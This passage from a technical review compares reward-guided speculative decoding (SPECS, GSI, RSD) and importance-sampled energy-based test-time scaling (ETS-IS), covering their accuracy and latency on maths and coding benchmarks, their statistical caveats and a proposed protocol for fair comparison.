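Cemri and colleagues prove a bound for a whole answer of H blocks:

KL(output ‖ p_tilt) ≤ order of H · C² · exp(2β · r_max) / n^(3/2)

up to logarithmic factors, where r_max is the largest possible reward and C is the largest value of w for any block times the largest value of 1/w. This is the KL divergence that, multiplied by λ, gives the shortfall in the original objective. GSI's first theorem bounds the divergence in the other direction, and only for one step. Geuter and colleagues describe the SPECS bound as requiring infinitely long blocks, but the current version covers finite ones.

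The SPECS theorem makes two assumptions that don't hold in practice. It assumes that the number of candidates is random and follows a Poisson distribution, and that the process reward model is ideal, meaning that exp(βr) equals the energy after the block divided by the energy before it. Multiplying these ratios over the whole answer gives the correct tilt, which solves the problem of step-by-step rewards noted above, but no one has such a reward model. Cemri and colleagues also tested a simple rule that sets β to twice the token budget, which makes the factor exp(2β · r_max) enormous.

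The table compares SPECS with beam search, in which the large model writes all the candidates and the reward alone determines which to keep. Both methods used 16 candidates per step.

| Models and test | SPECS accuracy | Beam search accuracy | SPECS time | Beam search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, AMC23 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 28.8 s | 35.0 s |
| Qwen2.5, MATH500 | 81.0% | 75.5% | 15.8 s | 21.3 s |
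| Qwen2.5, OlympiadBench | 44.0% | 43.7% | 24.6 s | 25.4 s |
| Llama 3, AMC23 | 36.3% | 32.5% | 44.2 s | 32.1 s |
| Llama 3, MATH500 | 44.0% | 39.0% | 22.9 s | 18.9 s |
| Llama 3, OlympiadBench | 20.0% | 22.0% | 31.7 s | 30.1 s |

SPECS was faster with the Qwen2.5 models and slower with the Llama models, where rewards were rarely high enough to let the small model write. On AMC23, the large Llama model wrote 98% of the steps. The test sets were small, with 40 problems in AMC23 and 100 in each of the other two.

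With the Qwen2.5 models and 16 candidates, removing the weight term log w from the selection lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 48.6% on AMC23, from 81.0% to 74.5% on MATH500 and from 44.0% to 33.1% on OlympiadBench. Starting with the small model instead of the large one hardly affected accuracy but took longer. Cemri and colleagues also tested a version of RSD that picks the best of n drafts before applying its threshold. With 16 candidates, it came within two points of SPECS on MATH500 but scored only 50.0% on AMC23.

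### GSI's speed and accuracy

Geuter and colleagues tested GSI on MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, GSM8K and the science subjects of MMLU. They used up to 500 problems from each benchmark and repeated every run with three random seeds. They tested two pairs of models, Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A separate 7-billion-parameter model supplied the rewards.

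The Qwen3 models had these average accuracies:

| Drafts per step | GSI | RSD | Soft best-of-n, small model | Soft best-of-n, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 57.4% | 51.5% | 67.5% |
| 4 | 65.2% | 60.8% | 56.6% | 68.9% |
| 16 | 66.9% | 60.9% | 58.5% | 69.4% |
| 64 | 67.0% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 69.6% |
| 256 | 67.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 70.0% |

With 16 drafts, GSI closes about three-quarters of the gap between the small and large models. RSD closes less than a quarter, because its fixed reward threshold becomes easier to pass as drafts are added, so its behaviour approaches soft best-of-n with the small model alone. With 16 drafts, RSD keeps 98.2% of the small model's steps, and GSI keeps 91.5%.

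The differences were smaller with Qwen2.5-Math, whose two models are closer in ability. With 16 drafts, GSI averaged 60.0%, RSD 58.7%, the small model 57.8% and the large model 62.1%.

RSD did much worse in Geuter and colleagues' tests than in Liao and colleagues' own. With the same Qwen2.5-Math pair, reward model and threshold, it scored 74.0% on MATH500 with one draft, compared with the 83.2% Liao and colleagues reported. Liao and colleagues always took each model's most likely token, while Geuter and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Random sampling may have hurt RSD more than it hurt the large model, whose accuracy differed by only about three points between the two papers.

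GSI was more accurate with the fallback than without it, although only the version without it has the distributional guarantee. The gap narrowed as n grew. With more drafts, q is more likely to have written a step that p_ref would also choose, so there is less for the fallback to correct.

The next table gives running times for GSI and for soft best-of-n with the large model. The time per answer is the time per step multiplied by the average number of steps, which was usually higher for GSI.

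| Models | Drafts | GSI, per step | Large model, per step | GSI, per answer | Large model, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1 | 0.35 s | 0.59 s | 8.4 s | 13.7 s |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 0.56 s | 0.83 s | 15.0 s | 20.7 s |
| Qwen3 | 16 | 1.21 s | 1.82 s | 33.3 s | 45.1 s |
| Qwen3 | 64 | 3.26 s | 4.75 s | 93.9 s | 119.7 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1 | 0.33 s | 0.39 s | 2.9 s | 3.6 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 4 | 0.43 s | 0.57 s | 4.6 s | 5.8 s |
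| Qwen2.5-Math | 16 | 0.72 s | 0.94 s | 8.2 s | 9.9 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 64 | 1.78 s | 1.99 s | 21.4 s | 21.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 256 | 5.80 s | 5.88 s | 75.4 s | 65.3 s |

With Qwen3 and 16 drafts, GSI takes a third less time per step and 26% less per answer. With Qwen2.5-Math and 256 drafts, it saves almost no time per step, and the extra steps make its answers about 15% slower. Large batches leave so little idle capacity that even soft best-of-n with the small model alone takes 5.46 seconds per step, so no method that starts by generating 256 drafts with that model could save much time.

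The comparison also depends on giving both methods the same number of drafts. With one draft per step, soft best-of-n is ordinary sampling from the large model. For Qwen3, this scored 67.5% in 13.7 seconds per answer, which was faster and more accurate than GSI with 4, 16 or 64 drafts. Of the GSI settings in the table, only a single draft was faster, and it scored six points lower. With Qwen2.5-Math, the large model with four drafts scored 61.3% in 5.8 seconds, which beats GSI with 16 drafts (60.0% in 8.2 seconds). GSI with four drafts falls between the large model with one draft and with four, in both time and accuracy.

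GSI's speed advantage might be larger with a different setup. The 7-billion-parameter reward model took up a significant share of the running time, so a smaller one would increase the relative saving. The reward model and p_ref could also score the drafts at the same time, which the tested code didn't do.

It is unclear whether GSI or SPECS is more accurate. Geuter and colleagues reported that GSI with four drafts beat the published SPECS result on MATH500 by 11.5 points. But that SPECS result came from general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, while GSI used the maths versions. When Cemri and colleagues ran SPECS with the maths versions, it scored 82.4% to GSI's 81.2% with four drafts and 85.7% to 82.2% with 16. It also led by 2.0 and 3.4 points on OlympiadBench. They didn't report running times for these tests.

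### Setting β and the threshold

In GSI, β sets both how strongly the target favours reward and how far a given log w moves the adjusted reward. A log w of −4 lowers the adjusted reward by 0.5 at β = 8 and by 0.2 at β = 20. Selection depends only on the weights at β = 0 and only on the reward at very large β.

Geuter and colleagues tried β values from 0 to 1,000 on MATH500. The share of accepted drafts changed abruptly between β = 8 and β = 20. The best value varied with the number of drafts, but 20 gave the highest accuracy overall.

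Further tests with Qwen2.5-Math used thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.5. Higher thresholds led to more frequent use of the large model, which raised both accuracy and running time. A threshold of 0.5 gave the best trade-off between the two for small n, while higher thresholds worked better for larger n.

At the top of this range, GSI almost always rejects the drafts. Rewards can't exceed 1, so a draft needs a weight of at least exp(10), or about 22,000, to pass u = 1.5 at β = 20. Weights average 1 under q, so any one draft has at most a 1 in 22,000 chance of a weight that large. Even with 256 drafts, the chance that any passes is at most about 1%. GSI at this setting is essentially soft best-of-n with the large model, plus the time spent on rejected drafts.

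### What the adjusted reward catches and misses

One MATH500 problem asks for the average price of 43 stamps that cost 233 cents in total. The small model calculated 233/43 as about 5.488 and rounded it to 5.5. The reward model gave this step 0.998, but the step's adjusted reward was only 0.148, because p_ref was about 24 million times less likely than q to write it (log w = −17, at β = 20). GSI fell back to the large model, which calculated 5.4186 and rounded it correctly to 5.4. RSD accepted the same mistake from the small model, with a reward of 0.999.

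The weights can also lead GSI to reject a correct step. In a problem about complex numbers, the small model correctly found cos θ = (1 + √5)/4, but the step's adjusted reward was 0.412 and GSI rejected it. The large model then derived the same equation in different words before continuing. The answer was still correct, so the rejection only added time. On MATH500, RSD solved only three problems that GSI didn't.

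A more serious error appears in an MMLU question about the seventh cranial nerve. The small model wrote garbled text, including "Soft Problem" instead of "soft palate" when naming muscles. GSI accepted this step with an adjusted reward of 3.062. Because the plain reward is at most 1, log w must have been at least 41.

Since weights average 1 under q, the chance of finding one that large among four drafts is less than 1 in 10^17, yet the next step in the same answer also had an implausibly large weight (log w of at least 23). The stored log-probabilities for this text were therefore probably not those of the distribution that q had sampled from. This mismatch put nonsense into the answer in GSI, whereas in ETS-IS a similar mismatch only adds error to the energies.

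## What the substitution saves and costs in ETS

In Li and colleagues' experiments, sampling the completions from a proposal model that needs less compute made ETS faster but less accurate. With Qwen3-8B, much of the time saved came from smaller sampling budgets, and the proposal model saved little time at equal settings. It saved far more time with the diffusion model LLaDA-8B.

### Models, benchmarks and hardware

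Li and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B as the proposal model for Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode switched off in both, and Fast-dLLM as the proposal model for LLaDA-8B-Instruct. They tested on MATH500 (500 problems), GSM8K (1,319), HumanEval (164) and the Diamond subset of GPQA (198 multiple-choice questions). Each method gave one final answer per problem, with a limit of 512 tokens for Qwen3-8B. The experiments ran on four Nvidia H20-3e processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each.

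Latency here means a method's running time divided by the time the same model takes to answer once without guidance. Because each processor starts its next problem without waiting for the others, the figures measure how quickly a method finishes a whole benchmark. The wait for a single answer could follow a different pattern.

The best-of-n baseline is ETS with one guidance step, and it nearly always picks an answer that agrees with the majority. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-8B, in per cent:

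| Benchmark | Unguided | Best-of-n | ETS | ETS-IS | Same M, K and I for ETS and ETS-IS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 72.4 | 66.2 | No |
| GSM8K | 89.39 | 94.09 | 94.24 | 91.81 | Yes |
| GPQA | 34.34 | 38.89 | 38.38 | 38.89 | Yes |
| HumanEval | 58.54 | 67.07 | 71.34 | 68.90 | No |

Li and colleagues report that average accuracy fell from 69.34% with ETS to 66.45% with ETS-IS, while latency fell from 7.35 to 5.26 times that of generating a single answer. The four ETS accuracies in the table actually average 69.09%, so the loss is 2.6 points instead of 2.9. ETS-IS kept about 69% of ETS's gain over the unguided model and took 72% as long as ETS.

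Best-of-n, which needs no second model or importance weights, averaged 66.31% at 5.16 times a single answer, almost the same result as ETS-IS. That average gives every benchmark equal weight, although GSM8K has eight times as many problems as HumanEval. Of all 2,181 problems, best-of-n solved 1,754 and ETS-IS solved 1,732.

The latencies are similar because Li and colleagues first looked for a strong ETS configuration and then adjusted it with best-of-n's latency as a guide. They also report the best accuracy each method achieved within a latency limit, which suggests that they chose the settings on the test problems. Choosing settings this way would favour ETS-IS because it has more of them to try: M, K and I, compared with only n for best-of-n.

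Another option is to train the model with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B trained this way on competition maths averaged 65.98%, and it took only as long as generating a single answer. ETS-IS scores half a point higher without training, but takes about five times as long per answer.

### Equal settings

Comparing ETS with ETS-IS at the same M, K and I isolates the effect of the proposal model. This comparison is possible on two benchmarks for Qwen3-8B and three for LLaDA-8B.

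| Reference model and benchmark | ETS latency | ETS-IS latency | Time saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 6.21 | 5.33 | 14% | −2.43 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 5.71 | 5.50 | 4% | +0.51 |
| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | 30.9 | 17.2 | 44% | −0.15 |
| LLaDA-8B, GPQA | 57.1 | 19.1 | 67% | −4.04 |
| LLaDA-8B, HumanEval | 47.7 | 21.6 | 55% | −0.61 |

With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the substitution saved a seventh of the time and lost half of ETS's gain over the unguided model. The loss is 2.4 points, or 32 problems. That is about 2.5 standard errors if the two runs are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Using fewer candidates would probably have been a better way to save the time. If running time were proportional to the number of candidates, M, ETS with 13 candidates would have finished as quickly as ETS-IS did with 15. In practice, running time grows more slowly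 than M, so ETS would have needed somewhat fewer than 13. But best-of-n scored within 0.2 points of ETS on this benchmark, so dropping a few candidates is unlikely to lower the score by 2.4 points.

ETS-IS gains half a point on GPQA, but that is a single question. GPQA is also a weak test of the weights, because the grader takes the first capital letter in the response as the answer. If that letter appears early, every completion of a candidate gives the same answer, and it hardly matters which model writes the rest.

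On MATH500, the settings changed along with the proposal model. ETS generated 115 times the length of one answer, and ETS-IS generated 82.5 times. The smaller figure corresponds to 15 candidates, three completions each and four guidance steps, where ETS had used 10 candidates and eight steps. Li and colleagues also timed these runs separately on eight processors:

| Method | Answer lengths generated | Total time (min:s) | Time per answer length |
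|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 1 | 15:07 | 907 s |
| Best-of-n | 50 | 37:26 | 44.9 s |
| ETS | 115 | 62:32 | 32.6 s |
| ETS-IS | 82.5 | 43:35 | 31.7 s |

ETS-IS took 30% less time than ETS but generated 28% less text, so it was only 3% faster per answer length generated. The comparison is imperfect because candidates make up a larger share of the text in ETS-IS (15 of 82.5 answer lengths, compared with 10 of 115 in ETS), and ETS-IS spends less time waiting because it has half as many guidance steps. Still, if the small model had made the completions much faster, the time per answer length should have fallen clearly.

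The 6.2-point loss on MATH500 therefore reflects both the weaker model ETS-IS used for completions and its having half as many guidance steps, since fewer steps tend to lower accuracy on their own. The 2.4-point loss on HumanEval, which amounts to only four problems, may likewise reflect both the weaker model and having fewer candidates than the 20 in ETS.

In the separate timings, ETS took 4.1 times as long as a single answer on MATH500, but in the main experiments it took 9.85 times as long. The number of processors differs, but Li and colleagues don't explain why the ratio should change so much. Scheduling each processor to move on independently cut running time by 32.6% for ETS, 27.6% for ETS-IS and only 7.5% for best-of-n. ETS-IS took 16% longer than best-of-n on MATH500 with this scheduling and 49% longer without it. The difference between the averages of 5.26 and 5.16 is tiny compared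 with these effects.

### Why Qwen3-8B gained so little speed

On GSM8K, ETS-IS generates 82.5 answer lengths of text per problem. Qwen3-8B still generates the candidates, which account for 15 of these. Qwen3-1.7B generates the other 67.5, but Qwen3-8B has to score them.

Because Qwen3-8B generated many completions in parallel, ETS produced the same 82.5 answer lengths of text in 6.21 times the time needed for one answer. This batching left less time for a smaller model to save.

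The measured latencies give a rough estimate of the time saved per completion. Completions make up 82% of the generated text on GSM8K and 60% of the sequential length (1.5 of 2.5 answers). If their share of ETS's running time lies between these two figures, a 14% reduction in the total means that generating and scoring a completion with the proposal model took 76% to 83% as long as generating one with Qwen3-8B. By the break-even rule, the substitution is worthwhile only if the weights and the change of model raise the variance by less than about 20% to 30%.

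The actual increase was probably larger. On its own, the small model solves 69% of GSM8K problems and the large model solves 89%. If every problem had these success rates and both models worded their solutions alike, it would take about 3.7 completions from the small model to match one from the large model. Differences in wording would usually raise that number. Success rates that vary between problems would also change it, but the number would have to fall by about two-thirds for the substitution to break even.

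The saving might be larger on a GPU with more computing power than the H20. The H20 has much less computing power than Nvidia's H100 but somewhat faster memory, so it is relatively fast at generating text and relatively slow at scoring it. ETS-IS takes generation away from Qwen3-8B and adds scoring.

### LLaDA-8B

The savings are much larger for LLaDA-8B because it gains little from batching. Its running time in ETS is roughly the time for one answer multiplied by the number of answer lengths it generates. On GPQA, for example, it generates 57.5 answer lengths and takes 57.1 times as long as it does for one answer. Faster completions therefore shorten the run almost in proportion.

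Assuming that running time is proportional to the amount of text generated gives a rough estimate of how much Fast-dLLM sped up the completions. On GSM8K, LLaDA-8B used ten candidates, one completion each and four guidance steps, so completions made up 60% of the text. A total saving of 44% means that the completions ran about 3.8 times as fast. On GPQA and HumanEval, it used five candidates, three completions each and eight steps, so completions made up 91% of the text. The same calculation gives speedups of 3.7 on GPQA and 2.5 on HumanEval. GSM8K had the smallest saving because candidates took up 40% of ETS's original running time, which would have remained even if the completions had taken no time.

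Computing exact weights might reduce these savings, since it is unclear which ratio the experiments used for Fast-dLLM's text.

At equal settings, ETS-IS answered two fewer problems correctly than ETS on GSM8K, one fewer on HumanEval and eight fewer on GPQA. Only the GPQA loss is noticeable, and with 198 questions even that is less than one standard error if the runs are independent. But it removes nearly all of the benefit of guidance on GPQA, where ETS answered nine more questions correctly than the unguided model and ETS-IS answered one more.

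ETS and ETS-IS used the same settings except on MATH500, where ETS used 15 candidates with one completion each and four guidance steps, and ETS-IS used five candidates with three completions each and eight steps. ETS-IS generated 50% more text but took 65% less time, and its accuracy was 1.8 points lower. Having fewer candidates could account for some of that loss, since adding candidates improves accuracy more than adding completions does.

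Over all four benchmarks, ETS-IS averaged 49.36% at 16.1 times the latency of a single answer, and best-of-n averaged 48.90% at 17.4 times. This comparison favours ETS-IS, because only it used Fast-dLLM. If Fast-dLLM had also written the answers for best-of-n, a speedup of 2.5 to 3.8 times would have cut best-of-n's latency to between 5 and 7 times that of a single answer. Its accuracy might have changed slightly, although Fast-dLLM is designed to preserve the quality of the text. A similar test could use Fast-dLLM for both the candidates and the completions in ETS. Fast-dLLM would then be the reference model, and no importance weights would be needed.

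### Longer answers

The variance of the weights grows exponentially with the length of the completions, so ETS-IS should fall further behind ETS as answers get longer. Li and colleagues varied the token limit for Qwen3-8B, with these accuracies:

| Benchmark and token limit | Unguided | Best-of-n | ETS | ETS-IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 256 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 55.6 | 49.4 |
| MATH500, 512 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 72.4 | 66.2 |
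| MATH500, 1,024 | 67.2 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 75.0 |
| HumanEval, 256 | 60.98 | 67.07 | 68.90 | 62.80 |
| HumanEval, 512 | 58.54 | 67.07 | 71.34 | 68.90 |
| HumanEval, 1,024 | 61.59 | 62.20 | 67.07 | 60.37 |

The expected pattern doesn't appear. On MATH500, ETS-IS trailed ETS by 6.2 points at the two lower limits and by 1.8 points at 1,024 tokens. On HumanEval, the gap went from 6.1 points to 2.4 and then to 6.7 as the limit rose. Raising the limit lengthens only the answers that would otherwise have been cut off, so this tests the effect of length indirectly. Still, many MATH500 answers must have become longer, since the unguided model gained 7.2 points from the last increase.

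ETS-IS beats best-of-n in only two of the six rows, both at 512 tokens, the limit used in the main experiments. If the settings suit that length better than others, the main results overstate how well ETS-IS would compare with best-of-n at other lengths.

### AIME24

The best result for ETS-IS is on AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which require long answers. ETS-IS scored 22.40% and took 2.82 times as long as generating a single answer. ETS scored 18.54% and took 4.03 times as long, while the unguided model scored 16.25%. The proposal model seems to have improved both speed and accuracy here.

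Li and colleagues attribute this to ETS-IS generating completions faster, which lets it draw more of them in the same time. This could be right if ETS had too few candidates. If one candidate in ten is on the way to a correct solution, five candidates will include none of these 59% of the time, and fifteen will include none 21% of the time. ETS gained only 2.3 points over the unguided model on AIME24, compared with 12.4 on MATH500. Too few candidates could explain the small gain on AIME24, but so could a majority vote that is often wrong.

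However, more samples can't explain a lasting advantage, because with a fixed reward both methods target the same reward-tilted distribution, and at equal settings ETS approximates it with less noise. If more samples explain the result, running ETS with the settings of ETS-IS should match or beat the 22.40%, although it would take longer. Li and colleagues don't report M, K and I for these runs, so we can't check whether ETS-IS drew more samples, which it would have had to do in 30% less time than ETS took.

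The difference could also be due to chance. The evaluation in Li and colleagues' code averages over 32 attempts at each problem, so the scores correspond to 215, 178 and 156 correct answers out of 960. If all the attempts were independent, the lead of 37 correct answers would be about two standard errors. But repeated attempts don't add problems to the benchmark, which has only 30. A rise of 58 percentage points in the success rate on just two problems, with no change on the rest, would produce the whole lead.

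Long answers should also make the weights vary much more. With a χ² of 0.01 per token, the average squared weight over 2,000 tokens is about 4·10^8, which is too large for three completions to give a usable estimate of an energy. Yet ETS-IS scored six points higher than the unguided model, when it would have scored about the same if its selection were random.

The strength of the reward may explain this. At λ = 0.1, a completion that matches the majority answer gains 10 in its log total. The log weights of two 2,000-token completions would typically differ by about 6 under the same assumption, so a completion that matches the majority would still outweigh one that doesn't about 94% of the time. ETS-IS would then steer towards candidates that can reach the majority answer and choose among them largely at random. Its output could be more accurate than the unguided model's without being close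 to the reward-tilted distribution. In that case the weights would add mostly noise, and leaving them out might work as well and take less time.

The published results aren't enough to test this idea, because Li and colleagues report no statistics on the weights, such as their average or the effective sample size, and no run without the weights.

### A fair comparison

A comparison has to test separately whether the proposal model saves time, whether the weights help, and whether a simpler method would do as well. The following procedure would do this for a given pair of models.

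1. **Measure time under identical conditions.** Every method should run on the same processors, with the same software and scheduling. *Power-SMC* takes this approach, measuring elapsed time on identical hardware and dividing by the time of a single answer. Counts of tokens or arithmetic can't replace the measurement. In a robotics experiment in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026), removing 47.9% of the arithmetic in each pass made the system only 1.152 times as fast.

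2. **Report cost and waiting time separately.** *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) uses total samples and total tokens for cost, and sampling rounds and sequential tokens for latency. For ETS-IS, the tokens that p_ref writes, the tokens that q writes and the tokens that p_ref only scores should have separate counts, because they take different amounts of time.

3. **Compare three versions at equal budget.** With M, K and I fixed, p_ref writes the completions in one version, q writes them with weights in another, and q writes them with every weight set to 1 in the last. The difference between the first two is the effect of the substitution, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the weights. One set of runs should use the true answers as the reward, so that the proposal model's votes can't affect the result.

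4. **Compare all the methods at equal latency.** Each method gets the same time limits, for example three, five and seven times a single answer, and its best settings within each limit. Those settings should come from separate problems. ETS can meet a tighter limit by using fewer candidates, and the unweighted version can use the time it saves on scoring for more completions.

5. **Include best-of-n with each model.** If p_ref does as well by writing whole answers, the energies aren't worth estimating. If q does as well alone, p_ref isn't necessary. Any acceleration that ETS-IS gets, such as Fast-dLLM, should be available to best-of-n too.

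6. **Repeat the runs and compare problem by problem.** *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) averages over five random seeds on AIME24 and three on MATH500. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) takes the difference between two conditions on each problem and checks whether the 95% interval of the average difference excludes zero. This is a different test from checking whether the intervals of two separate averages overlap, and usually a more sensitive one, because problems that are easy or hard for both methods cancel out.

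The number of problems limits how small a difference step 6 can detect. If two methods disagree on 10% of problems and are about equally accurate, a single run on 500 problems gives an interval of about ±2.8 points around the difference in accuracy. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 960 problems. GSM8K is large enough, but HumanEval, GPQA and AIME24 are not.

If the unweighted version matches ETS-IS, the weights may be unnecessary because the two models agree closely, or useless because they are too noisy. Recording the weights at each guidance step would distinguish these cases, since most weights would be close to 1 if the models agree, and a few would dominate the rest if the weights are too noisy.

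Best-of-n with Qwen3-1.7B is the only part of step 5 with fairly clear results so far. It averaged 51.70%, well below ETS-IS at 66.45%. On MATH500 it scored 58.8%, slightly less than a single answer from Qwen3-8B. It used much less computation than ETS-IS, but extra votes can't help on problems where the small model's most common answer is wrong.

### When to use ETS-IS

Li and colleagues recommend ETS-IS for tight budgets, where they say it offers efficient initial gains, and ordinary ETS for larger budgets, where it reaches a higher peak accuracy. They add that ETS-IS matches or improves on ETS's trade-off between accuracy and time in some settings.

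The results support the advice to use ETS on larger budgets, since it has the highest average accuracy for both reference models. The case for ETS-IS on a tight budget is weak for Qwen3-8B, because best-of-n was about as accurate in the same time. The case is stronger for LLaDA-8B when ETS-IS is compared with unaccelerated ETS, although Fast-dLLM might help best-of-n just as much.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the ETS-IS results. The closest outside work, Geuter and colleagues' GSI, also uses a small model's samples to approximate a large model's tilted distribution, but it doesn't test ETS-IS. The ETS code is public and includes the AIME24 evaluation, so other researchers could run the missing comparisons.
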